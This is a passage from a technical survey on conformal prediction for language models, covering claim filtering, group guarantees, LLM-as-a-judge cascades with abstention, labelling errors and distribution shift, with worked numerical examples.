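This could easily happen, because a model tends to make more mistakes on obscure topics and may repeat the same mistake each time it answers, which gives the false claim a high score. The threshold is then too strict for common topics and too lenient for rare ones. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found that filtered biographies of people who probably appear less in the training data were substantially less likely to meet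 the accuracy standard.

A group's error rate can be even higher than 70%. If a share α of all answers may contain an error and a group makes up a share δ of the questions, the group's error rate can be as high as α/δ. With α = 10%, a group that makes up 10% of the questions could get an error in every answer. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor predicting how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predicted ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25, as long as few patients are that young.

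### Why no method can protect every individual

A patient would prefer conditional coverage, which means that the prediction set contains the truth with probability 1 − α for people with exactly the same characteristics:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for (almost) every x.

Vladimir Vovk, in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), showed that this is impossible without assumptions about the data, unless the sets are uninformative. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the result as follows. Suppose a method has conditional coverage for every data distribution. Then for any distribution in which no exact input has a positive probability,

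P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α, for every input x and every possible answer y.

So at a 90% level, every answer, however absurd, must be in the set at least 90% of the time. A method that ignores the data and lists every possible answer 90% of the time, and nothing otherwise, would do as well. If the answer is a number, the predicted range has infinite average length.

To see why, take a patient with exact characteristics x and an absurd outcome y, such as a fall in blood pressure of 500 units. Suppose a second population matches the real one, except that one person in a billion has exactly characteristics x and outcome y. In that population, everyone with characteristics x has outcome y, so a method with conditional coverage must include y in the set for x at least 90% of the time.

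But a sample of 1,000 people from the second population has at most a one in a million chance of including such a person. If it includes none, it looks just like a sample from the real population, and the method's output depends only on the sample. The method must therefore include y at least 89.9999% of the time in the real population too. Making such people even rarer brings this figure as close to 90% as we like.

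The result applies to well-behaved distributions as well as strange ones. A method can't give narrow ranges for smooth data and wide ranges for other data, because a finite sample can't rule out an exception at a single point.

The same argument applies to deleting claims if we replace the absurd outcome with an answer to one particular prompt in which every claim is false. A filter that guaranteed at least a 90% chance of leaving no false claims for every prompt would then have to delete everything at least 90% of the time. An exact prompt may have a positive probability because text can repeat, but this barely changes the conclusion for a prompt that is very unlikely to appear in the calibration data.

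Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, such as 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Raising overall coverage to 99% would achieve this, because even if all the misses fell within one such group, they would affect at most 10% of it. But the sets would be much larger, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. The guarantee is hard to meet because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of unrelated people. A useful guarantee is possible if it covers only a limited class of groups, such as patients who resemble one another.

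### Guarantees for chosen groups

If the groups don't overlap, each can have its own threshold, as cancer and benign tissue did in the biopsy study. In the invented example, rare topics might need a threshold of 0.93 and common ones only 0.70.

Separate thresholds don't work when groups overlap, as medical specialties and data sources do, or when risk varies with a number such as a topic's popularity. Cherian and colleagues handle these cases by making the threshold a function of several features. They fit this function with quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile instead of an average.

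For a 90% target, the regression charges 0.9 per unit when an answer's lowest safe threshold is above the fitted value and 0.1 per unit when it is below. Suppose the function includes a term that raises or lowers the threshold for medical questions only. Raising it by a small amount h changes the total charge by

−0.9h × (medical answers above) + 0.1h × (medical answers below).

At the best fit this is zero, so nine medical answers fall below the threshold for every one above it. The filter therefore works for 90% of medical answers, and for 90% of answers in every other group with its own term, including groups that overlap.

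This argument covers only the answers used in the fit. To extend it to a new answer, the method includes that answer in the regression and tries every possible value of its unknown lowest safe threshold, as full conformal prediction does with labels. With a small random adjustment, the result is

P(filtered answer is acceptable | the prompt is in group G) = 1 − α, for every chosen group G.

This guarantee still holds only on average over calibration sets. It also requires someone to choose the groups in advance, and an omitted group gets only the protection that the chosen terms happen to give it. Adding groups usually means deleting more claims.

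Cherian and colleagues tested the method on biographies that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote about 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. They grouped the people by their page views in January 2023. The scores were so poor at separating true claims from false ones that the researchers counted a biography with up to three false claims as acceptable. Unlike the single threshold, the group method was accurate at every level of popularity. It kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones.

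The smallest group, people with under 100 views, made up only 1.5% of the calibration set, or about 88 of 5,890 biographies. If a separate threshold were set from those 88 biographies, coverage at a 90% target would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A valid group guarantee would therefore still be fairly loose for this group, which needs it most.

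### Correct but useless answers

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as correct under all these guarantees. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 wrote five sentences about a Colombian high jumper, and the filter replaced them with a statement of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine. That may be the best response to a biography full of errors, but a system could meet any target by answering every question this way.

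Deleting claims can also mislead readers when every remaining claim is true. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people of that name and wrote that it needed more information to tell which one the user meant. The filtered answer described only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes and didn't indicate that there were others. The guarantee assumes that a text is correct whenever each of its claims is, which ignores omissions. It also assumes that the model joining the claims adds nothing new.

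One remedy is a better score. Cherian and colleagues used training data to find the combination of four existing scores that kept the most claims after filtering. On medical questions, with a target of no false claims in 90% of answers, the filter kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% when it used only agreement between repeated answers. The improvement comes from the combined score rather than the group guarantees, which tend to make the filter remove more claims on difficult topics.

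Keeping 39% of the claims still leaves most answers fragmentary, so Cherian and colleagues also let the target vary. Using separate data, they predict how far the target must fall to keep at least 70% of the claims for a particular prompt, and they report the resulting probability with the answer. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target kept nearly all of it. The reported probabilities ranged from 50 to 85% and matched the observed frequencies well. The guarantee thus becomes a form of calibration. Among prompts in a chosen group with a reported probability of 70 to 80%, between 70 and 80% of the answers are free of false claims. However, a patient who is told 63% still has to check whether the answer contains a mistake.

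#### Descriptions of images

*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) applies claim filtering to models that describe images. Earlier work scored each claim with CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image. *IntroConformal* instead shows the original model the image and the claim, asks whether the claim is true, and uses the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score. It bounds the average share of false claims per answer with risk control, as for accepted answers, and counts an answer whose claims have all been removed as having no false claims.

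The table shows the results on 100 test photographs. The last two columns show the average share of false claims in the answers a user would see, which is the reported error divided by the share of answers with any claims left.

| Model | Emptied, CLIP | Emptied, yes/no | False claims in the rest, CLIP | False claims in the rest, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57% | 25% | 24% | 7% |
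| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65% | 23% | 27% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 51% | 13% | 21% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 42% | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 30% | 0% | 9% | 4% |

With CLIP scores, LLaVA's reported error was 10.2%, within the guaranteed limit of 17%, yet about 24% of the claims in its remaining answers were false. The guarantee is weaker than the paper's description of it, which is that at least 83% of retained claims are factual on average, because answers left with no claims lower the average error. A user who wants to limit errors in the visible answers needs a bound on the accepted-error rate.

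The limit is 17% rather than the nominal 10% because the method considers up to 20,000 thresholds with only 400 calibration images. The yes/no score didn't always help. On detailed captions of birds, cars and dogs, it raised the share of LLaVA answers with every claim removed from 61% to 78%.

#### Choosing another answer instead of editing one

Deleting claims especially damages a chain of reasoning. When asked to add three powers of the imaginary unit i, GPT-4 got one of them wrong. The filter removed the wrong step and the final sum, so the user had to finish the problem. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by choosing among complete answers. The model writes 20 answers to the same question, and the system multiplies the scores of the claims in each answer. It then picks at random from the answers whose product reaches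 a threshold, with "I don't know" as a further option.

In the experiments, "I don't know" starts with a weight of 0.1 and the 20 answers share the other 0.9 equally. If only four answers pass the threshold, their combined weight is 0.18, so the system declines to answer with probability 0.1/0.28, or 36%. If none pass, it always declines. Calibration sets the threshold so that the probability of giving an answer with a false claim is at most α. This guarantee holds for finite samples when the system chooses among the 20 answers, but only in the limit when it samples from the model's full range of answers.

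Emmenegger and colleagues compared this with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, using Llama 3.3 70B on 682 biographies and 500 maths problems. Both methods met their targets, which independently supports the filter's guarantee on much larger samples than the original 50. But the filter often left maths answers incomplete at targets of 60% and above. When the sampling method did answer, its answers were more often complete at higher targets, presumably partly because it declined the harder questions.

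GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model that graded usefulness, rated the sampling method's biographies higher when only answered questions counted, but the filter did better when refusals counted too. The sampled biographies that weren't refusals were also slightly more likely than the filtered ones to contain a false claim. Nobody has yet compared the two methods with human readers in this experiment, and readers with different needs might well disagree about whether a partial biography is better than none.

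### When another model decides what is true

Calibration requires a label for every claim, and a long answer can contain dozens. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled claims by hand because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by paid crowd workers. Larger studies mostly use language models to label claims. In the medical experiment by Cherian and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers and also judged whether a reference answer supported each claim. Language models also wrote some of the reference answers. In one collection of 1,077 questions, only 201 had an answer by a physician.

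The guarantee then applies to the labels and not to the truth. Whether this matters depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels. Suppose a share p of the retained claims is false, and the labelling model gets a random share e of all labels wrong. The share labelled false is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + e(1 − 2p),

which is higher than p whenever fewer than half the claims are false. With p = 5% and e = 10%, it is 14%. Random mistakes therefore make the filter look worse than it is, and calibration responds with a stricter threshold. Atabuzzaman and colleagues confirmed this by flipping labels at random for LLaVA's descriptions of photographs.

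| Labels flipped | True error on test images | Answers emptied |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 25% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 54% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 68% |
| 15% | under 0.1% | 77% |

The guarantee survived random mistakes, but usefulness fell sharply. Mistakes in one direction are more dangerous. If the labelling model labels a third of all false claims as true and never labels a true claim as false, a measured error rate of 10% means a true rate of 15%. This is a realistic worry because the labelling model may make the same factual errors as the model that wrote the claims, and the claims containing those errors are the most likely to have high scores.

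For two of their three tasks, Atabuzzaman and colleagues took labels from GPT-5.4. One person checked 372 of the claims and agreed with the model's labels for 86% of them. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the other 14% were mostly false claims that the model had accepted, which would weaken the guarantee, or true claims that it had rejected, which would only make the filter stricter.

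A more direct check is to draw a fresh random sample of filtered answers and have people look for errors in those that the labels call entirely correct. If ε is the share of all filtered answers that pass by the labels but contain a real error, then

P(filtered answer contains a real error) ≤ α + ε.

Suppose people check 300 such answers and find errors in 12. The estimate of ε is then at most 4%, so a 90% guarantee based on the labels corresponds to a true guarantee of about 86%, before allowing for sampling error. If they find no errors, ε is below about 1% at 95% confidence. This takes far less work than labelling thousands of answers by hand, although it can't catch errors that the checkers also miss.

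## Language models as judges: guaranteeing agreement with human raters

Developers often use one language model as a judge of other models' answers. Usually the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one, and a benchmark reports how often each model wins. The judge's mistakes distort the benchmark, and its confidence is a poor guide to where they are, because judges are post-trained models and tend to be overconfident. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 49.7% right, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.39. (One model got only 20% right, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the study presumably counted verdicts that changed with the order of the answers as wrong.)

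Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let the judge leave doubtful comparisons undecided. For the comparisons it does decide, they guarantee that

P(judge's choice = human preference | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α,

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. The human preference is the majority's choice if several people rated the comparison, and otherwise a single person's vote. To find the threshold λ, they count each disagreement with humans as an error and test thresholds in order, as for question answering.

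### Simulating several annotators

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but a poor score leaves many comparisons undecided. Jung and colleagues compute their score by prompting the judge to predict how individual annotators would vote. Each prompt shows one annotator's choices on five comparisons, followed by the new comparison. They repeat this for five annotators and average the probabilities. If the five probabilities for answer A are 90, 80, 95, 30 and 60%, the judge picks A with 71% confidence.

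The table shows results for GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers. The last row shows results from prompts in which coin flips replaced the annotators' choices.

| Source of confidence | Agreement with humans | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 72.4% | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Stated confidence | 72.4% | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| Simulated annotators | 73.4% | 0.095 | 0.723 |
| Simulated annotators, random choices | 72.0% | 0.113 | 0.705 |

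Most of the improvement remained with random choices, so it seems to come mainly from averaging over different prompts rather than from imitating people. Real choices mattered more on a set of summaries, where the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.039 with them and 0.079 without them.

A kind of averaging that takes fewer calls may work better. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) show the judge each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities, which lowers confidence whenever the verdict depends on the order. With Qwen2.5 14B as the judge, this gave AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.81 on three benchmarks with two calls per comparison, while simulated annotators gave 0.60 to 0.63 with five.

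### How overconfidence lowers the answer rate

In this invented example, two judges each agree with humans on 780 of 1,000 calibration comparisons. We want at most 15% disagreement among decided comparisons, with δ = 10%. The first judge is well calibrated, but the second has an average confidence of 89%, 11 points above its accuracy.

| Judge | Threshold | Decided | Disagreements | Upper bound | Result |
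|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 95% | 300 | 15 (5%) | 7.0% | pass |
| Calibrated | 85% | 600 | 60 (10%) | 11.8% | pass |
| Calibrated | 60% | 1,000 | 220 (22%) | 23.8% | fail |
| Overconfident | 99% | 200 | 20 (10%) | 13.3% | pass |
| Overconfident | 95% | 800 | 140 (17.5%) | 19.3% | fail |

The same guarantee covers both judges, but the calibrated one can decide 60% of comparisons and the overconfident one only 20%. If we had trusted every verdict with at least 85% confidence, the overconfident judge would have disagreed with humans 17.5% of the time.

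The answer rate falls because the overconfident judge gives 95% confidence to many comparisons it gets wrong. Inflating the confidences without changing the order of the comparisons would not have lowered the answer rate.

### Passing doubtful comparisons to a stronger judge

Jung and colleagues start with a cheap judge, Mistral 7B. If its confidence is below its threshold, the comparison goes to GPT-3.5 Turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4 Turbo. If GPT-4 Turbo's confidence is also below its threshold, the comparison stays undecided.

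Each of the three judges is calibrated on the comparisons that the earlier ones left undecided, and is allowed a failure probability of δ/3. The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it can exceed α only if at least one judge's rate does, which happens with probability at most δ.

The table shows averages over 1,000 random splits of each dataset, with δ = 10%.

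| Dataset | Calibration comparisons | Target agreement | Answer rate | Splits that met the target | Share of verdicts from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 500 | 90% | 56% | 90.8% | 44% |
| ChatArena (chatbot answers) | 500 | 85% | 63% | 91.0% | 18% |
| Auto-J (mixed tasks) | 392 | 80% | 43% | 90.2% | 29% |

When GPT-4 decided every comparison, it agreed with humans about 78% of the time on ChatArena and 63% on Auto-J, and it missed the target in every split of all three datasets. When it could abstain below an uncorrected threshold, it met the targets in only 48 to 57% of splits. The cascade's guarantee also held on ChatArena when the chatbots in the calibration set differed from those in the test set, although the answer rate fell to 55%.

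The average agreement on ChatArena was 85.8%, oddly close to the 85% target. With about 316 decided calibration comparisons, the exact binomial bound on the disagreement rate stays within the 15% limit only if at most about 12% of them are disagreements, so we would expect an average agreement of around 88%. Some detail of the experiment probably differs from its description.

Whether the cascade saves money depends on the agreement target. At the 85% target, with one prompt per judge instead of five simulated annotators, it cost 66% as much as using GPT-4 for everything but decided only 61% of comparisons, so each decided comparison cost slightly more than with GPT-4. Using five simulated annotators raised the share decided only to 63% and the cost to 2.8 times that of a single GPT-4 call per comparison. At an 80% target, the cascade with one prompt per judge decided 78% of comparisons at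 22% of the cost of using GPT-4 for everything, and a version without GPT-4 decided 68% at 13% of that cost. These figures count only payments to OpenAI and exclude any cost of running Mistral.

### Newer judges and methods

Judges have improved a great deal since these experiments. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra got 93.1% of JudgeBench right. The paper also tested GPT-6 in combination with JEV, a much cheaper judge that returns only label probabilities, passing pairs to GPT-6 when JEV's confidence was below 90%. The combination was right on 93.4% of 1,610 held-out pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much.

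This cascade decides every pair, but nothing bounds its error rate, and a threshold chosen on too little data can lower accuracy. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge and a threshold chosen on 96 pairs, 32 of them from JudgeBench, the cascade was 4.8 points less accurate on the rest of JudgeBench than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. The researchers later used a more cautious rule and 100 labelled pairs from each of two new tasks. The cascade then matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it sent 74% of the pairs to the stronger judge and saved only a quarter of the fee.

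A cascade also can't correct a confident error by the first judge, and comparing judges may not reveal the error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that three low-priced language models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. On some tasks, confidence is no help. When JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 looked for false statements in general answers without a reference text, they agreed with human labels only 54 to 56% of the time, though their average confidence was 91 to 96%.

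Recalibrating a judge on one task can make it worse on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this on 13 judges, most of them small, and eight kinds of task. Platt scaling fitted on a different task had a harm rate of 34%, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task.

Badshah and colleagues instead try to decide more comparisons by bounding the disagreement rate only on average over calibration sets. With a 10% limit, Llama 3.1 70B decided 54% of comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and 94% on RewardBench, which mixes chat, safety and reasoning. Disagreement was just under 10% on both.

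However, their theorem does not hold for every confidence score. Suppose a judge disagrees with humans 22% of the time and its confidence is unrelated to whether it disagrees. Their rule accepts some verdicts whenever the ten most confident calibration verdicts all agree with humans, which happens about 8% of the time. The verdicts it accepts on new comparisons will then disagree with humans 22% of the time, not 10%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) keeps the exact binomial bound and instead raises the answer rate by giving uncertain cases a second kind of evaluation.

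A judge's confidence becomes less informative when it has to pick the best of many answers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares agreement with humans at 20 confidence thresholds. When Qwen2.5 72B judged summaries with five candidates, the stricter threshold had lower agreement in 14% of pairs of thresholds. With 20 candidates, this rose to 34%. A procedure that tests thresholds in order may then stop early and leave most cases undecided. The paper therefore uses conformal prediction to make a shortlist and lets the judge choose from it only when the judge is confident. If each stage has a 10% error limit, the guaranteed agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. This guarantee also assumes that the shortlist is no less reliable when the judge is confident.

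### Intervals for scores

Some judges give a score from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between answers. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to turn such scores into intervals meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time. On 1,600 summaries rated by three people each, the paper's preferred method with GPT-4o mini produced intervals for factual consistency that contained the human rating 91% of the time and were 0.7 points wide on average. The intervals for coherence contained it 90% of the time, but they were 2.6 points wide on a scale that spans only four points, so they do little to narrow down the rating of an individual summary.

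Coverage was often too low on reasoning tasks with about 200 examples each, and one method averaged only 73%. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the calibration sets were too small, but small calibration sets don't lower average coverage. The cause may be something else, such as using the same examples to fit and calibrate the intervals.

Widening the intervals to the nearest possible ratings helped. For example, an interval from 2.2 to 3.9 becomes 2 to 4, which adds the two ratings just outside it.

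The midpoint of the interval was also much closer to the human rating than the judge's own score was. For fluency, the average squared error fell from 3.9 to 0.4. Much of this improvement probably came from correcting a judge that was consistently too harsh or too lenient, since the rank correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.22 to 0.33. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities, gave almost the same correlation, 0.32, without any human labels.

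### Human raters disagree and can be wrong

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people agreed with each other on 81% of comparisons in MT-Bench and 66% in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbot answers. If a share q of people prefer one answer, two people chosen at random agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 66% when q is 78%. Even a judge that always picked the majority's choice could match an individual's vote in Chatbot Arena at most about 78% of the time, and less if some comparisons are more one-sided than others.

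That is about how often GPT-4 agreed with the single votes in ChatArena. If the 66% applies there, much of GPT-4's apparent error was disagreement between people. No confidence score can predict how an individual will vote when people are evenly split, so a judge can meet a higher target only by leaving such comparisons undecided. Raising agreement from 78% to 85% requires withholding judgment on at least 8% of comparisons, according to the formula Kotte used, but the cascade withheld it on 37%.

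Agreement with people also doesn't make a verdict correct. In an example from Jung and colleagues, one chatbot described Nikola Tesla as "a great electrical engineer" and another wrote a longer biography that called him "she" throughout. All the human raters preferred the second answer, and so did Mistral 7B, so the verdict counts as a success under the guarantee. When judges and raters share a preference for longer answers, calibrating on the raters' votes can't remove it.

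Labels meant to be objective can be wrong too. *JEV-as-a-Judge* includes a human check of 26 answers that both JEV and GPT-6 appeared to misjudge on HaluEval, a test for made-up facts. The evidence contradicted or failed to support the benchmark's label in 24 of the 26 cases. A developer who cares about correctness therefore needs calibration labels from people who have checked the facts.

### Undecided comparisons can bias a benchmark

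A benchmark that leaves out undecided comparisons measures performance on a selected group of comparisons. Jung and colleagues had three to five people rate each of 600 ChatArena comparisons. On average, 90% of raters chose the majority's answer on comparisons the judges had decided, and 82% did on those the judges had left undecided. The judges therefore tend to leave out comparisons on which people disagree more. This is sensible for each comparison, but it can distort the benchmark's overall result.

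Suppose people prefer model X to model Y in 70% of 600 decided comparisons and in 50% of 400 undecided ones.

| Comparisons | Number | Won by X |
|---|---|---|
| Decided | 600 | 420 (70%) |
| Undecided | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 620 (62%) |

The benchmark would report 70% instead of 62%, even if the judge agreed with humans on every comparison it decided. The ranking can also reverse. If X won 55% of the decided comparisons but only 40% of the others, it would lose overall with 49%. The decided comparisons in the table alone show only that X's overall win rate is between 42 and 82%.

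Judges also differ in which items they abstain on. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) let judges of image-based answers reply "N/A" to deliberately flawed test items. GPT-5 mini did so for more than half of the items in some categories, while a model trained specifically as a judge rarely did. Two judges with the same guarantee could therefore produce different scores by deciding different comparisons.

Errors among the decided comparisons add a separate bias. If the judge reverses 15% of human preferences in each direction, a true win rate of θ becomes 0.15 + 0.7θ on average, so 70% becomes 64%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction. If the judge recognizes a share q₁ of correct answers and a share q₀ of incorrect ones, the corrected score is

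(raw score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 70%, a raw score of 60% corresponds to a true accuracy of 50%, and a raw score of 84% to a true accuracy of 90%. Evaluators have to estimate q₀ and q₁ from human labels, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming they are the same for every model evaluated. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can rank the worse one higher.

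The correction doesn't recover the undecided comparisons, but people can rate a random sample of them. If they rate 100 of the 400 in the example, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 12 percentage points for that group at 90% confidence. The group makes up 40% of the benchmark, so it adds about 5 points of uncertainty to the overall win rate.

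## Changing data: when the guarantee fails and what can replace it

Every guarantee so far assumes that new cases resemble the calibration set. This assumption can fail when a hospital buys a new scanner, customers start asking about a new product, or a recession raises default rates among borrowers who look the same on paper as before. These are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the calibration data and the data the model is later used on. The shift can be in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them, and each remedy handles only some of these changes.

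### Confidence on unfamiliar data

A change in the data would do less harm if a model's confidence fell as fast as its accuracy, because a system could then withhold more answers. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether this happens in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, using photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of strength. As the distortions got stronger, accuracy fell and calibration got worse for every method they tried.

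They compared an ordinary network, a temperature-scaled one, and an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They also tested models that predict ad clicks, replacing some input values at random. The table shows the ECE at the median and upper quartile of the shifted datasets.

| Data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
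|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Ad clicks, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling still helped on the distorted photographs, but on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 versions it left an average gap of at least 18 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The temperature is a single number chosen on clean images, so it doesn't change when accuracy drops. On ad clicks, calibration was worse with temperature scaling than without it.

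Ensembles did much better on photographs, probably because their networks make similar predictions on familiar images and different ones on strange images. If one network gives a blurred picture a 95% probability of being a cat and another gives it 5%, the average is 50%. Doubling the number of pattern detectors in a single network didn't produce a similar improvement, so the ensemble's extra size doesn't explain it. Five networks were enough for most of the improvement, but they required five times as much computation as one. On ad clicks, the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network.

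Some inputs belong to none of the classes a model can predict. Most of the methods gave confident answers when networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on letters. In a test on DNA sequences that mixed ten known classes of bacteria with unknown ones, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more.

A language model's confidence can be just as insensitive to a change of dataset. In Kotte's experiments, average confidence was 81% on both TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and NQ Open, a set of questions typed into Google, but the error rate was 44% on TriviaQA and 80% on NQ Open.

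### A valid guarantee that failed

Conformal guarantees can also fail when the data change. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) predicted the noise made by aircraft wing sections from five measurements and built prediction intervals with a target coverage of 90%. On ordinary test data, coverage averaged 90.2% over 5,000 random splits. They then resampled the test data so that low sound frequencies and one other kind of input became more common. With the same model and intervals, coverage fell to 82.2%.

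Thresholds for accepting answers can transfer even less well to new data. Kotte chose thresholds for a 10% error target on one dataset and used them on another, for example moving from names in news articles to names in social media posts. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded 10% in 14 of 16 transfers, where it ranged from 19 to 100%. In the other two, the system answered almost nothing.

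This is weaker evidence about guarantees than it seems, because the transferred thresholds never had a valid guarantee. Even on the original datasets, none of Kotte's bounds could certify a 10% error rate for names or factual questions. The new datasets were also hard for these models, with overall error rates of 40 to 84%. By the formula for minimum abstention, any method would have had to withhold between a third and four fifths of the answers to reach 10%. Shen's result is clearer evidence, because thresholds certified for science questions missed their target on a test of misconceptions.

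### Reweighting the calibration cases

If only the mix of inputs has changed, we can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose a model predicts delivery times. Two thirds of the calibration deliveries were in the city and one third in the countryside, but now the proportions are reversed. City deliveries are now half as common, so each gets a weight of 0.5, and rural deliveries are twice as common, so each gets a weight of 2.

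We have nine calibration deliveries and want 80% coverage for a new rural one. As in ordinary conformal prediction, we treat the new delivery's error as infinite because its real error is unknown. The weights add up to 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 2 + 2 = 11, and each delivery's share is its weight divided by 11.

| Error in minutes | Area | Ordinary share | Weighted share | Weighted running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
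| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | city | 10% each | 4.5% each | 23% |
| 7 | rural | 10% | 18.2% | 41% |
| 8 | city | 10% | 4.5% | 45% |
| 10 | rural | 10% | 18.2% | 64% |
| 12 | rural | 10% | 18.2% | 82% |
| infinite | new, rural | 10% | 18.2% | 100% |

The ordinary running total reaches 80% at 10 minutes, so the ordinary interval is the predicted time plus or minus 10 minutes. The weighted total reaches 80% only at 12 minutes, so the weighted interval is wider.

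To see why this works, suppose we know all ten deliveries but not which one is new. Under exchangeability, each has a one in ten chance of being the new one. After the change, a rural delivery is four times as likely as a city delivery to be the new one, and each delivery's weighted share is its probability of being the new one. The rank argument still holds with these weighted shares in place of equal ones, and Tibshirani and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α.

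Reweighting uses the data less efficiently. With a 90% target, the ordinary method would still give 12 minutes, but the weighted interval would be infinitely wide, because the infinite error has more than 10% of the weight. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is 81/13.5 = 6 here, instead of nine. In the wing experiment, weighting with the true ratios restored average coverage to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between splits. An unweighted method with the effective number of cases varied almost exactly as much.

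The ratios are rarely known, but we can estimate them without any new outcomes. We train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If it gives a rural delivery a two-thirds probability of being new, the weight is (2/3) / (1/3) = 2. Weights estimated this way gave 91.0% coverage in the wing experiment. However, the guarantee now depends on another learned model's probabilities. One type of classifier sometimes gave an input a 100% probability of being new, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers had to cap its probabilities at 99%.

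The method makes two further assumptions:

- The relation between inputs and outcomes must stay the same. If rural roads have got worse, old rural deliveries are a poor guide to new ones, whatever their weight.
- Every kind of new input must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration data. No weighting of city and rural deliveries can help with deliveries by boat.

A new scanner can violate both assumptions. If only the rate of each outcome changes, such as when cancer becomes more common among the patients tested, a different version weights the cases by outcome instead. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit this version to Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas.

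Estimating the ratio is much harder for images or text than for five measurements. Recent papers on this problem include *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) and *KMM-CP* (2026). *KMM-CP* uses kernel mean matching, which weights the calibration inputs to match the new ones on average across many features. Its coverage theorem still requires new inputs to fall where calibration inputs do.

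### Bounding the loss of coverage

Often nobody knows how the data are changing, only that old cases are less relevant than recent ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the user give each calibration case a fixed weight between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and bound how much coverage can be lost. For independent cases,

loss of coverage ≤ 2 · Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

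where wᵢ is the weight of case i, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution that case i came from and the distribution of the new case. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If the default rate rises from 10 to 13% and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.03.

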